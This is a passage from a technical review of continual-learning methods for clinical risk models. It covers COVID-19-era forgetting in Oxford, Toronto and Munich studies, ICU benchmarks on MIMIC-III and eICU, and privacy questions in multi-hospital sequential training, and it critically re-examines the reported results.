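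A value near 1 means the step continues in the direction of earlier training. Batches with many wrong labels tend to give longer gradients that point in a different direction. For example, if the model has learned that low oxygen saturation precedes deterioration, a batch with reversed labels pushes the weights towards the opposite association.

A second, tiny network then learns to predict whether a step will help or harm the model. To train it, the program applies each batch's gradient to a copy of the model and checks whether the copy's AUROC on validation patients improves. During the real update, the tiny network takes only the length and the cosine as input, and the program skips any step that the network predicts to be harmful.

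Thakur and colleagues trained a model on Oxford patients from 2016 and updated it on 2017, 2018, 2019 and the two COVID-19 datasets. To simulate bad labels, they picked half or three quarters of the new batches at random and flipped about 80% of the labels in each. With ordinary training, performance on 2016 patients fell by 24.4% when half the batches were bad and by 44.4% when three quarters were. Relative drops of this size would take an AUROC of 0.886, the score of the 2019 model above, to 0.67 and 0.49, and 0.49 is no better than guessing. The filter prevented the losses due to label noise, and the model still adapted to COVID-19 patients. When half the batches were bad, the DMI loss, an existing method for noisy labels, did about as well as the filter in many of the tests.

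The label noise in this experiment is much cruder than the errors a hospital would meet. Only about 1% of the 2019 records come before a deterioration, so a batch of 512 should contain around 6 positive labels. Flipping 80% of the labels raises that to around 400. Counting the positive labels would catch such a batch without a second network. More realistic errors, such as a ward recording changes in oxygen support a few hours late, would alter the gradients far less, and the experiment doesn't test whether the filter detects them.

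The filter also has trouble in principle with a real concept shift. If a new disease reverses the meaning of a clinical sign, correctly labelled patients push the weights against the historical direction, just as mislabelled ones would. If the validation patients come from the old population, the filter will tend to reject the steps that the new disease requires.

### Updates that changed nothing, and updates that erased

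The same experiment without label noise covers a longer period than the low-loss-path study. The model from 2016 performed very well on patients from 2017 and 2018, and updating it on those years didn't noticeably improve it or cause forgetting. On 2019 patients, the old model was good but no longer the best possible, and updating it on 2019 records helped. On COVID-19 patients, it was practically unusable until it had been trained on some of their records.

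Forgetting followed the same pattern. Performance on 2016 patients held steady through the updates on 2017 and 2018 data, then fell by a relative 9.88% after the first COVID-19 dataset and 15% after the second. In the low-loss-path study, fine-tuning reduced performance on 2019 patients by 5.6% and 10.9% at the same two stages. Both studies use data from the same hospitals and many of the same COVID-19 patients, so they do not independently confirm each other.

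The filter reduced this forgetting but did not remove it. Thakur and colleagues attribute the reduction partly to the model adapting less, because the filter rejected much of the noisy data. They then added a memory of 50,000 records, divided equally among earlier populations, and mixed those records into each update. They call this GDumb, but it is closer to ordinary replay because training continues from the existing weights. With this memory, the COVID-19 updates no longer caused a significant drop in performance on patients from 2016 to 2019.

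### Updating only when the patients change

In Oxford, a hospital that updated its model every year would have gained nothing from the first two updates. It could instead update only when there are signs that its patients have changed. Levy's team in New York used calibration error to detect such changes, but had to wait 28 days for each outcome. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to detect changes without outcomes.

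The researchers used records of 143,049 patients who stayed on general medical wards at seven Toronto hospitals between January 2010 and August 2020. Their model is an LSTM, a type of neural network that processes measurements in sequence. Every 24 hours it estimates the probability that a patient will die in hospital within two weeks. They trained it on data up to 2018 and simulated its deployment from March 2019 through August 2020.

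To detect a shift, the program runs a network trained on the reference data over a reference sample and over recent patients, and compares the two sets of predictions. The comparison uses the maximum mean discrepancy. If $k$ measures how similar two predictions are, $p$ and $p'$ are predictions for reference patients, and $q$ and $q'$ are predictions for recent ones, then

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(p,p') + \mathbb{E}\,k(q,q') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(p,q)$$

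The value is near zero when predictions in the two groups follow the same distribution, because patients are then as similar across the groups as within them. A statistical test is used to judge whether the value is too large to be due to chance. Subasri and colleagues chose this combination after testing several alternatives on artificial shifts, such as added noise and swapped features.

The detector found no shift when it compared all pandemic patients with earlier ones. With a moving window of 14 days, it found one in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown. A brief change can disappear in an average over several months. The detector also raised alarms for reasons unrelated to any disease. At one hospital, doctors changed how many BNP tests (for heart failure) and D-dimer tests (for clots) they ordered, and the detector flagged each change as a shift. It did not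 flag an upgrade of the troponin test for heart attacks at two other hospitals.

A detector that monitors only predictions can't detect a pure concept shift, such as when patients arrive with the same readings as before but a new disease has made those readings more dangerous. The model gives the same predictions, so only outcomes can reveal the shift. In a real outbreak the readings usually change too, so the detector may still raise an alarm, but the absence of an alarm doesn't prove that a model is safe. A change in the mix of patients can also set off an alarm while the model remains accurate. Although the detector works without outcomes, updating the model after an alarm requires them.

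Subasri and colleagues compared updates at fixed intervals of 7 to 60 days with updates triggered by a detected shift, and the triggered updates did better. The best settings combined an update interval of 120 days, training data from the previous 60 days, a test on 1,000 hospital stays and a strict threshold for the alarm ($p < 0.01$). An 18-month simulation allows only about four updates at that interval, and the team appears to have chosen the settings on the same 18 months it used to report results. For both reasons, the same values may not be best at another hospital.

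Training for longer at each update led to catastrophic forgetting and overfitting. This fits the theory, in which the first steps away from the old weights do little harm and later ones do more. Updating on all patients worked better than updating only on those whose outcomes the model had predicted correctly, or only on those it had flagged as likely to die. Similarly, when the team fine-tuned a model on increasing amounts of data from community hospitals, its performance at academic hospitals steadily got worse.

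The Toronto study supports triggered updating over a locked model in the first wave of the pandemic (reported $p = 0.007$), but gives no usable estimate of how much it helps. The reported AUROC gain of 0.44 is hard to believe. Even if the updated model had been perfect, the locked one could have scored no more than 0.56. If the updated model had scored a more realistic 0.85, the locked one would have scored 0.41, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The other AUROC gains in the paper, from training across hospitals, are 0.04 to 0.05.

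### A screening app that learns from each X-ray

*From Lab to Pocket* (Falero, Kabir and Homaira, 2024) presents an Android app that uses incremental learning to sort chest X-rays into COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal. When a doctor confirms a diagnosis, a server trains the network on that single image, which takes about a second. The app has not been used in a clinic.

To choose an updating method, the team trained a network on 25 batches of public X-ray images and tested it on the same 1,500 images after each batch. Forgetting here is the average of the largest accuracy losses, in percentage points.

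| Method | Average accuracy | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Learning without forgetting | 94.44% | 0.91 |
| GDumb, 1,280 stored images | 94.33% | 1.13 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 94.28% | 1.19 |
| GEM | 92.43% | 3.82 |

The top three are too close to separate, since their accuracy varied by 0.7 to 2 points from batch to batch. The paper also gives the winner an "overall performance" of 71.99%, well below its 94% accuracy, because the formula averages accuracy with a rescaled forgetting score. A model with perfect accuracy and no forgetting would score only 75%.

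Low forgetting was to be expected because the batches came from two merged image collections, not from successive waves or hospitals. When batches resemble each other, training on a new one is unlikely to conflict with earlier training. Forgetting was far greater in the Oxford network when its patients changed from general inpatients to people with COVID-19. Falero and colleagues measured the app's speed and battery use on real phones but left clinical tests to future work.

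### Do the old patients matter?

Researchers disagree about whether hospitals should care about forgetting, and the Oxford group has argued both sides. *Self-Aware SGD* mostly sets the problem aside because Thakur and colleagues wanted a model that only has to work on the newest patients in a changing population. Two months later, in the low-loss-path paper, Thakur and colleagues treated forgetting as a serious obstacle to clinical use. They pointed out that the changes caused by COVID-19 might reverse after the pandemic, so a model may again have to make predictions for patients like those in its earlier training data.

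Surgical records from Munich show such a reversal. Andonov, Ulm and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms*, predicted deaths around the time of an operation. Emergencies made up 18.0% of cases before the pandemic, 22.8% in the first wave and 18.3% in the months after it. An XGBoost model trained before the pandemic and never updated had an AUROC of 0.951 on pre-pandemic patients, 0.914 in the first wave, 0.931 just after it and 0.944 in the second wave. Its performance recovered because the mix of patients returned to nearly what it had been before the pandemic. The size of the first-wave drop is uncertain, as is whether there was one, because only 22 patients died in that period.

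The Munich team also retrained its models with first-wave patients included, which seemed to backfire. Between the first and second waves, the retrained neural network scored 0.747, against 0.907 for the pre-pandemic network. Andonov and colleagues conclude that hospitals should avoid retraining too early, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. First-wave patients made up only 2% of the training data, and the retrained network was already worse on its own validation patients (0.877 against 0.942), nearly all of them from before the pandemic. A poor choice of settings or an unlucky training run therefore seems a more likely cause than the new records.

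The interval around 0.747 is also very wide, from 0.608 to 0.887. The paper reports that the retrained XGBoost model identified 46.2% of deaths in the same months, with an interval consistent with 6 out of 13, although 61 patients died in that period. The old and retrained models may therefore not have been tested on the same patients. Because the team retrained on old and new records together, the experiment does not show catastrophic forgetting in the strict sense. XGBoost's score fell much less after retraining, from 0.931 to 0.907.

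Letting a model forget past patients is most justified for the first COVID-19 patients. They had no vaccine, few effective treatments and an early variant of the virus, and that combination is unlikely to return. In New York, survival among COVID-19 inpatients rose so much that a model still using the early risks would have overestimated the risk of death for nearly all later patients.

But the Oxford network's forgetting affected general inpatients with heart failure, asthma or ordinary pneumonia, while its score on the first wave barely changed. Hospitals kept treating these general inpatients throughout 2020 and 2021, often on the same day as patients with COVID-19, but the Oxford datasets for those years leave them out because the team kept only confirmed COVID-19 cases. In a model that covers a whole hospital, forgetting would start to do harm with the first update, long before any return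 to normal.

How much a hospital needs to protect against forgetting depends on whether it can tell the two groups of patients apart. If a quick virus test can separate them, the hospital can keep the old network for one group and fine-tune a copy for the other, so forgetting in the copy does no harm. If it has to use one model for everyone, replay is the better choice on this evidence, since GDumb prevented about two thirds of the performance loss that fine-tuning caused on 2019 patients, with little visible loss of performance on new ones. Andonov and colleagues suggest running the old and updated models side by side for a while after each update and comparing their results. In Oxford, the most informative comparison would be on patients admitted without COVID-19 during the pandemic, because their care had changed but their illnesses had not.

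## Controlled benchmarks on hospital records

When COVID-19 reached Oxford, the disease, the treatments and the mix of patients changed together, so it's impossible to tell from those records which change made the network forget. A benchmark is somewhat less realistic, but it can separate such causes. The experimenter divides existing records into domains by a chosen attribute, such as age or hospital, sets the order in which the model trains on the domains, and uses the same patients for every updating method. If two methods score differently, the difference comes from the methods or from chance.

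Most of the clinical benchmarks use two public databases of intensive-care stays. MIMIC-III holds more than 50,000 stays at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston from 2001 to 2012, and eICU holds more than 200,000 from hospitals across the United States.

### Two reference points

Outcomes are harder to predict for some groups of patients than for others, so a benchmark score means little by itself. Researchers compare it with a low reference score from fine-tuning on each domain in turn, and a high one from cumulative training, which trains on all the data so far each time a domain arrives. Cumulative training is replay with unlimited storage, and it differs from full retraining only in that the network can start from its existing weights.

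If $S$ is the average score over all domains at the end, a method closes this share of the gap between the references:

$$\frac{S_{\text{method}} - S_{\text{fine-tuning}}}{S_{\text{cumulative}} - S_{\text{fine-tuning}}}$$

If fine-tuning scores 60, cumulative training 70 and a method 65, the method closes half the gap. The calculation only makes sense if cumulative training does better than fine-tuning, which it doesn't always do. Armstrong and Clifton call cumulative training a "soft" upper bound because a method can beat it when training on later domains improves performance on earlier ones, or when the domains differ greatly in size.

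### Intensive-care patients in five different splits

Armstrong and Clifton published the first broad comparison of this kind on intensive-care records, as a preprint in 2021 and a conference paper in 2022. Their networks use 48 hourly sets of vital signs to predict whether a patient will die in hospital. They split the patients by age (seven groups), ethnicity (five), type of ward (eight), season (four) and hospital. They planned to include 155 hospitals but report results for up to 35.

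They put the domains in random order and let the replay methods store 256 examples from each. They tuned every method on only the first two domains, because a hospital can't tune a model on future patients. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of deaths the model flags and the share of survivors it doesn't flag. Random guessing gives 50%. The table shows the LSTM's final average over all domains; the LSTM is one of the four network types tested.

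| Method | Age | Ethnicity | Ward | Season | 35 hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative training | 64.3 | 60.6 | 58.2 | 65.9 | 56.9 |
| Fine-tuning | 62.8 | 67.6 | 56.6 | 67.8 | 52.0 |
| Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) | 63.6 | 66.8 | 58.8 | 66.9 | 52.5 |
| Synaptic intelligence | 62.8 | 67.3 | 58.9 | 67.6 | 52.4 |
| Learning without forgetting | 64.4 | 67.8 | 61.8 | 67.0 | 51.8 |
| Plain replay | 58.1 | 60.3 | 55.7 | 61.4 | 52.9 |
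| GEM | 60.6 | 57.8 | 57.4 | 60.1 | 55.5 |

Over a few domains, the three regularization methods did as well as fine-tuning or better, and learning without forgetting performed best overall. After 35 hospitals, all three had fallen to the level of fine-tuning. Armstrong and Clifton suggest that these methods only delay forgetting, because each new domain shrinks the region in which the weights can move.

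### When fine-tuning beats training on everything

In three of the four network types, fine-tuning scored 6 to 8 points higher than cumulative training on the ethnicity split and 2 to 3 points higher on the season split. On the ward split, it scored 5 points higher in one type, the convolutional network. The fourth type, the transformer, was erratic throughout and often predicted the same outcome for everyone. Taken at face value, the ethnicity results mean that a network trained on one ethnic group after another performed better across all the groups than one that kept training on everybody.

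These splits may have caused little forgetting, so there was little to prevent. That is probably true of the season split. Armstrong and Clifton say their models hardly forget there, and they attribute this to the way MIMIC-III obscures dates. Little forgetting would also explain why plain replay scored below fine-tuning on all four of the smaller splits in the table, and GEM on three of them, since protecting against forgetting can lower performance.

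Alternatively, the cumulative reference may have been weak, and several details support this. The team chose general settings, such as the learning rate and network size, for fine-tuning and reused them for everything else. They left out dropout, a standard method for reducing overfitting, and trained for 40 passes through the data on each new domain. If cumulative training followed the same schedule, data from the first of the five groups went through the network 200 times. One ethnic group also supplied more than three quarters of the training patients, but the final average counts all five groups equally.

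Choosing between these readings requires each domain's score just after the model trained on it, which is the starting point for backward transfer. A final average doesn't provide those scores. The table does show that not every split of hospital records produces catastrophic forgetting. Armstrong and Clifton's preprint has similar results for another outcome, acute respiratory failure. With patients split by age, fine-tuning ended between 3 points below and 2 points above cumulative training, depending on the network, and plain replay was usually worse than both.

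### Thirty-five hospitals in a row

Forgetting was clearest in this benchmark when the models were trained on one hospital after another. After 35 hospitals, fine-tuning scored 3.6 to 4.9 points lower than cumulative training in all three network types tested. GEM closed 47% of this gap in the convolutional network and 71% in the LSTM. In the simplest network, GEM scored 58.1, compared with 56.1 for cumulative training.

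Armstrong and Clifton conclude that only replay-based methods stay stable over many domains. Their final scores support this for GEM but give little support for the other replay-based methods. Plain replay closed at most 18% of the gap, and A-GEM, a more efficient variant of GEM, finished within half a point of fine-tuning.

The weak result for plain replay is odd. According to the paper, 256 records are about 0.5% of the eICU training data, which implies about 51,000 records in total, or an average of 330 for each of the 155 hospitals. A store of 256 would hold most of a typical hospital's patients, so replay should have come close to cumulative training. A fault in how the experiment stored or mixed the old records seems at least as likely as a weakness in replay itself, so I would not read the result as evidence against replay in general.

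The gap between fine-tuning and cumulative training also does not widen steadily. After 21 hospitals, fine-tuning matched cumulative training in two of the three networks. Every method's score rises and falls between checkpoints because each average covers a different set of hospitals. The evidence that forgetting builds up with the number of hospitals comes mostly from the last two checkpoints, at 28 and 35 hospitals.

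All these scores are also low. After 35 hospitals, fine-tuning had a balanced accuracy of 52%, which is what a model would score if it caught 10% of deaths and wrongly flagged 6% of survivors. Other researchers predicted death in hospital from the same two databases with an AUROC of about 0.85, which usually allows a balanced accuracy of around 77% with a well-placed cut-off. Balanced accuracy depends on the cut-off as well as on how the model ranks patients, so some of the loss may come from a shift in the general level of risk, which a hospital could correct by changing the intercept.

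### From Boston to four regions

Small hospitals more often take a model from a large hospital and train it further on their own patients than pass a model through 35 other hospitals. King and colleagues built their benchmark around the first case. They trained networks on the Boston records, updated them on patients from one of four US regions, and tested them on patients from both Boston and that region.

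The networks use 17 measurements for four tasks. The first is to predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours. The second, decompensation, is to predict every hour whether the patient will die within the next 24. The third, phenotyping, is to identify which of 25 conditions a patient has, and the fourth is to estimate the remaining length of stay. The table gives the average of the AUROCs on Boston patients and on the region's patients after the update. "Combined" is King and colleagues' own method, which joins EWC to a form of replay that spaces out the stored patients.

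| Task | Region | Fine-tuning | EWC | Replay | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phenotyping | South | 0.662 | 0.662 | 0.728 | 0.744 |
| | Midwest | 0.661 | 0.658 | 0.720 | 0.731 |
| | West | 0.669 | 0.679 | 0.725 | 0.732 |
| | Northeast | 0.677 | 0.679 | 0.718 | 0.722 |
| Death in hospital | South | 0.848 | 0.855 | 0.864 | 0.864 |
| | Midwest | 0.847 | 0.846 | 0.855 | 0.863 |
| | West | 0.846 | 0.847 | 0.859 | 0.860 |
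| | Northeast | 0.853 | 0.863 | 0.874 | 0.877 |
| Decompensation | South | 0.815 | 0.844 | 0.836 | 0.844 |
| | Midwest | 0.768 | 0.753 | 0.777 | 0.793 |
| | West | 0.800 | 0.806 | 0.789 | 0.797 |
| | Northeast | 0.864 | 0.865 | 0.839 | 0.850 |

Protection made a large difference only in phenotyping. In the South, the combined method raised the average score by 0.082 compared with fine-tuning. If the score on Southern patients was the same under both methods, the score on Boston patients must have been 0.164 higher with the combined method. King and colleagues report only the averages, so the actual split of the gain between the two groups is unknown.

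For death in hospital, the gain was 0.014 to 0.024. For decompensation, protection sometimes had no effect or made results worse. In the Northeast, fine-tuning scored 0.864 and replay scored 0.839. King and colleagues attribute fine-tuning's good results to the similarity between Boston and the regions on these tasks.

In their label counts, between 8.5% and 14.4% of patients died in the four regions, compared with 13.2% in Boston. Diagnoses differ much more. Coronary atherosclerosis is recorded for 32% of Boston patients, against 1.4% to 4.4% in the regions, and diabetes without complications for 19%, against 1.1% or less. Intensive care patients can't differ that much between regions, so the hospitals must be recording diagnoses differently, whereas death means the same thing everywhere. For phenotyping, fine-tuning probably replaced Boston's coding habits with local ones.

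The largest benefit in the benchmark is therefore less useful than it looks. A hospital in the South has no reason to predict which codes a Boston hospital would assign. Protection is useful there only if one model has to serve both hospitals, or if the old coding carries medical information that the new coding has lost.

Estimating the length of stay was the hardest task. King and colleagues scored it by kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 0 for guessing. The Boston model had a kappa of 0.331. After an update on Southern patients, the average kappa was 0.068 with fine-tuning and 0.200 with the combined method, which is about three times higher but still poor.

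EWC also adds little to the combined method. On phenotyping in the South, spaced replay alone reached 0.741, and adding EWC raised this to 0.744. The benchmark doesn't include cumulative training, so it can't show how much of the possible gain any of these methods achieved.

### An EWC that needs patient records

EWC can work without old records, but King and colleagues' program calculates the importance values during the update, from a store of $N_b$ old patients:

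$$F_i = \frac{1}{N_b}\left(\frac{\partial L_{\text{rep}}}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2$$

Here $L_{\text{rep}}$ is the model's loss on the stored patients, so the new hospital needs their records from Boston, 500 for phenotyping and death in hospital and 3,500 for the other two tasks. King and colleagues acknowledge that every method they tested requires some patient data to pass between clinics. EWC could avoid this if the Boston hospital calculated the values EWC needs before releasing the model and sent only those values instead of patient records.

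The formula may also explain why EWC didn't help with phenotyping. As printed, it squares the gradient computed over the whole store, rather than each patient's gradient separately. At a good solution, the gradients of individual patients largely cancel out, so the importance values are very small and the penalty hardly restrains the weights. Van de Ven's comparison showed that this kind of shortcut can need a far larger penalty strength, and King and colleagues tried none above 8. Their text describes a sum of squares, so their code may use a better formula than the printed one. Still, the result is weak evidence against EWC with properly computed importance values.

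### How many old records protection takes

Both benchmarks fixed the size of the store in advance, whereas Cho, Li and colleagues (2026) varied it in *Tree of Concepts*. Their method first fits a small decision tree to the earliest patients and freezes it. Each branch ends in a group defined by a rule that a doctor can read, such as older patients with low blood pressure. A network then learns to assign patients to these groups and to predict the outcome from the groups. Updates change the network but never the rules, so the explanations keep their meaning.

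The team divided MIMIC-III into four three-year periods and used data from patients' first 24 hours in intensive care to predict death in hospital. "Current" is the AUROC on the newest period, and "past" is the average AUROC on all earlier periods.

| Model | Stored records | Past | Current |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree of Concepts | 0 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Tree of Concepts | 512 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Tree of Concepts | 2,048 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
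| Tree of Concepts | 8,192 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| XGBoost | 0 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| XGBoost | 8,192 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

Without stored records, the new method forgot far more than XGBoost did. Its good retention comes from replaying a large number of them. The training set has 30,000 stays, so if the periods are of similar size, the 8,192 stored records are more than a third of all the data from before the last update. A hospital allowed to keep that many could probably keep all its records and retrain. A model trained on all periods together had an AUROC of 0.86, although Cho and colleagues warn against comparing that figure directly with the others.

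With the full store, the new method leads XGBoost by 0.02 on past patients and 0.01 on current ones, which is within the error of three runs. The results were almost the same when the team split patients by age instead of by period. Replay raised XGBoost from 0.70 to 0.74 on past patients, and the new method reached 0.76. The method's fixed rules are a better argument for it, but with the largest store the displayed rule is wrong for about one in six MIMIC-III patients, because the network assigned them to a different group from the one the tree would choose.

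The public version of MIMIC-III shifts each patient's dates by a random amount to protect privacy, and Armstrong and Clifton recommend its successor, MIMIC-IV, for experiments by year. Cho and colleagues list the exact years for each period in their split but do not explain how they recovered them.

### Methods that store little or nothing

The frozen system that Narayanan and colleagues tested on chest X-rays from four hospitals showed almost no forgetting, but this result needs to be read alongside those of the comparison methods. Scores are average balanced accuracy for recognizing tuberculosis after the fourth hospital.

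| Method | Stored images | Average score | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Concept PFN (frozen) | 128 | 0.749 | +0.009 |
| TabPFN on standard image features (frozen) | 128 | 0.668 | +0.012 |
| DER++ (a form of replay) | 128 | 0.777 | −0.065 |
| L2P | 0 | 0.642 | −0.128 |
| InfLoRA | 0 | 0.814 | +0.048 |

InfLoRA had the highest score without storing any images, and it got better at earlier hospitals as it learned from later ones. It adds a small set of trainable weights to a large pretrained image network and restricts each update to directions that don't conflict with the gradients of earlier updates. The best result here therefore didn't require frozen weights or stored patient data. However, InfLoRA trained on every image from each hospital. The frozen systems used only 32 per hospital, so they are more attractive where labelled images are scarce.

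In all the benchmarks so far, every domain records the same measurements. But in an outbreak, doctors start using new tests and drop old ones. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Heuristic Learning*, simulated such a change. Their method uses a large language model to write and revise a short program of readable rules. They built the first program from 1,000 MIMIC patients, then replaced one clinical score, SIRS, with a newer one, SOFA, and had the method revise its rules using 40 new patients.

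The revised program had an F1 score of 0.685, the highest of the methods tested, compared with 0.665 for a program written from scratch on the same 40 patients. (F1 combines the share of true cases a model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct.) This lead means very little, because a model that flags every patient has an F1 of 0.667 when equal numbers of patients have and don't have the outcome, and the reported accuracy is consistent with such a test set. The revised program came close to flagging everyone. It flagged 89% of the patients with the outcome and 71% of those without it, and its accuracy was 58.9%, against 59.1% for the program written from scratch. Xu and colleagues also point out that the two stages have different test sets, so the experiment can't measure forgetting directly.

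### Ten text tasks in eight orders

The experimenter chooses the order of the domains, and none of the studies above shows how much that order matters. Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of order in *MedCL-Bench* by training a language model on ten sets of biomedical texts in eight different orders. The tasks include answering questions about research papers, checking health claims and finding interactions between drugs. The figures are average accuracy on all ten tasks at the end of training.

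| Method | Worst order | Best order |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training on all ten | 75.2% | 77.0% |
| Adapters (small added modules, main network frozen) | 72.0% | 73.3% |
| GEM | 66.8% | 73.7% |
| Replay | 58.1% | 63.6% |
| Equal penalty on all weights | 51.9% | 69.9% |
| EWC | 41.3% | 56.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 19.4% | 36.2% |

Forgetting is much worse here than in the intensive-care benchmarks, as expected, because each dataset introduces a new prediction task with its own set of possible outcomes. A hospital that updates one risk model does not face this change of task. Replay did well given that it stored only five examples per task.

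The effect of order is more relevant to clinical models. Changing the order moved the result by 18 points for the method that penalizes all weights equally, more than most differences between methods. A test using only one order could have shown that method doing nearly as well as GEM or worse than EWC did in its best order. Zeng and colleagues compared the two penalties in each of eight orders, and the equal penalty beat EWC every time. Kirkpatrick and colleagues had found the opposite on scrambled digits.

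Rankings also changed with the network. In one of the orders, GEM scored 68.8% with the original language model but 38.2% with a small model of a different design, where plain fine-tuning scored 41.4%. A hospital therefore can't assume that the best method in a published benchmark will also be best for its own model. Replay took four to nine times as much computation as fine-tuning, while one joint training on all ten datasets took only about twice as much with the original model. Repeating the joint training after every new dataset would take more.

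### How far the benchmarks are from an outbreak

A benchmark that splits patients by age trains a model on one age group, then on the next, and never shows it the first group again. Real hospitals admit patients of all ages every week. Even at the peak of an epidemic wave, some new patients resemble earlier ones, so training on their records has the same effect as replay. Benchmarks that separate groups this cleanly therefore probably exaggerate forgetting.

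The experimenter also signals to the program when one domain ends and the next begins. EWC needs this signal to know when to compute its importance values, and most replay methods need it to divide up their stored data. A new virus variant spreads gradually, with no such signal. *Dynamic memory to alleviate catastrophic forgetting in continual learning with medical imaging* (Perkonigg, Hofmanninger and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for this harder case, in which scanners and protocols change at unknown times. The method keeps a varied set of past images and updates it as new ones come in.

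Splitting records by date avoids the problem, but testing for forgetting also requires scoring updated models on earlier periods. In *Continually-Adaptive Representation Learning Framework for Time-Sensitive Healthcare Applications*, Choudhuri, Jang and colleagues predicted *C. difficile* infections and transfers to intensive care at one Iowa hospital in the summer of 2008. They divided four months into three overlapping periods, started each update from the previous weights and penalized large changes to them. This cut the computing for each update by about two thirds. But they scored each model only on its own period, so the study can't show whether the penalty preserved what the model had learned from earlier ones.

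Both main databases predate COVID-19. They include many cases of pneumonia and respiratory failure, and differences between hospitals that matter in practice, but no disease that was new to the doctors treating it. King and colleagues do not report how the Boston model performed in each region before its update, so readers cannot compare these shifts with the one COVID-19 caused in Oxford.

Benchmarks also simplify the timing of outcomes by supplying each patient's outcome with the record, so the model can train on it immediately. In their Toronto simulation, Subasri and colleagues chose a training window that allowed for delays in obtaining and reporting labels. A method that adapts quickly in a benchmark may lose that advantage when its newest labels are weeks old.

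Calibration is the most serious omission from these benchmarks and the easiest to fix. They report AUROC, accuracy or F1, and Zeng and colleagues list calibration as future work. Some of the training procedures also distort calibration by inflating the predicted risk of death. Armstrong and Clifton give deaths extra weight in proportion to their rarity, and Cho and colleagues fill their store with equal numbers of deaths and survivors where they can.

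Since the data are public, other researchers could compute the calibration error on the same test patients. They could also test the Boston model with its weights unchanged and its output recalibrated for each region, which is the comparison a hospital needs most. Judging by the New York results, recalibration would correct most of the error in predicted risk. For predicting death, where the regions differ little from Boston, more elaborate methods might improve on it very little.

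## Multi-hospital experiments: learning in sequence without pooling patient records

Researchers can replay old records freely in a benchmark because MIMIC-III and eICU are open to anyone who completes the access procedure. Replay is harder for hospitals that want to train one model together, because some of the first hospital's patient records have to travel with the model, as the Boston records did in the benchmark by King and colleagues. Privacy law and data agreements restrict both keeping and moving such records, so several teams have looked for something less sensitive to send.

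### What the rules restrict

The storage limitation rule in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets an organization keep data that identify people only for as long as its purpose requires. Article 17 also gives people a right to have their data erased. Both rules have exceptions, such as for scientific research, so a hospital may be able to justify keeping a replay store of past patient records. But Tobaben, Alrawajfeh and colleagues (2024) warn in *Privacy Leakage via Output Label Space and Differentially Private Continual Learning* that keeping unprotected records from one update to the next can violate the storage rule.

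In the United States, the health privacy law HIPAA restricts the use of identifiable health records but not of de-identified ones. A hospital can de-identify records by removing 18 listed kinds of identifier, or by having an expert determine that the risk of re-identification is very small. The list includes dates more exact than the year, which makes it difficult to update a model month by month with records de-identified by the first method.

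### Sending on hidden representations

Amrollahi, Shashikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging clinical data across healthcare institutions for continual learning*, replaced the old records with the output of the network's first layer. Their method, WUPERR, predicts sepsis in intensive care four hours in advance. They tested it on 104,322 patients from UC San Diego Health, Emory University Hospital, Grady Hospital and Beth Israel Deaconess, in that order. The network uses 108 features, built from 40 clinical variables, their recent trends and the time since each measurement. Training goes as follows:

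1. The first hospital trains the whole network and then freezes its first layer for good.
2. It runs a random sample of its patients through that layer and stores the outputs, called hidden representations.
3. It sends the next hospital the network's weights, an importance value for each weight, and the stored representations.
4. The next hospital runs its own patients through the frozen layer. It trains the deeper layers on old and new representations together, with EWC's penalty on changes to important weights. Then it adds a sample of its own representations and passes everything on.

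The first layer has to stay frozen so that its output continues to match the stored representations. Freezing it reduced accuracy only slightly, because retraining mostly changed the deeper layers.

Amrollahi and colleagues fixed the alarm threshold at the first hospital, where it caught 80% of sepsis cases. The table gives the positive predictive value, the share of alarms that were correct, after training at all four hospitals.

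| Test patients | Fine-tuning | WUPERR |
|---|---|---|
| UC San Diego | 31.3% | 39.3% |
| Emory | 22.3% | 25.3% |
| Grady | 28.3% | 30.3% |

At San Diego, the positive predictive value was 37.3% right after training at the first hospital. Fine-tuning on three more hospitals raised false alarms per correct alarm from 1.7 to 2.2, while WUPERR lowered them to 1.5. At Emory, the AUROC fell from 0.93 to 0.90 with fine-tuning and stayed at 0.93 with WUPERR. WUPERR also did better than fine-tuning when the team changed the order of the hospitals.

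The experiment doesn't show how much the EWC penalty contributed. WUPERR beat both fine-tuning and EWC on every measure, but Amrollahi and colleagues don't claim that it beat replay of the representations alone. Their formula for the importance $I$ of a weight $\theta$ also makes the old values fade during training at a new hospital. After each pass $j$ through the data,

$$I(j) = 0.8\,I(j-1) + 0.2\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta}\right)^2$$

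After ten passes, only $0.8^{10}$, or 11%, of the value from earlier hospitals remains, so replay probably prevented much of the forgetting. The team didn't train a model on all four hospitals' pooled records, so it is unclear how much accuracy the hospitals would lose by keeping their records apart.

### Recovering records from representations

Amrollahi and colleagues describe WUPERR as privacy-preserving because no protected health information leaves a hospital, but they did not test whether someone could reconstruct that information. The first layer only multiplies features by weights, adds them up, and sets negative results to zero. The next hospital receives those weights with the model. Suppose one unit adds pulse and breathing rate to get 140, and another subtracts breathing rate from pulse to get 80. Anyone who has both results and knows the formulas can work out that the pulse is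 110 and the breathing rate is 30.

Recovering the original features is harder in a real network. Each zero replaces a negative number whose value is lost, and when a layer has fewer units than there are features, simple algebra can't recover them all. But many clinical features are related, which helps in estimating the missing ones. Each representation still describes one patient, so a hospital would be unwise to treat it as de-identified under HIPAA without an expert's assessment.

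The experiment used de-identified records, so the ethics boards waived consent. HIPAA doesn't stop hospitals from exchanging such records directly. WUPERR is therefore most relevant to hospitals whose records can't be de-identified without losing information the model needs, or whose agreements forbid sharing them at all.

### Drawing old patients out of the weights

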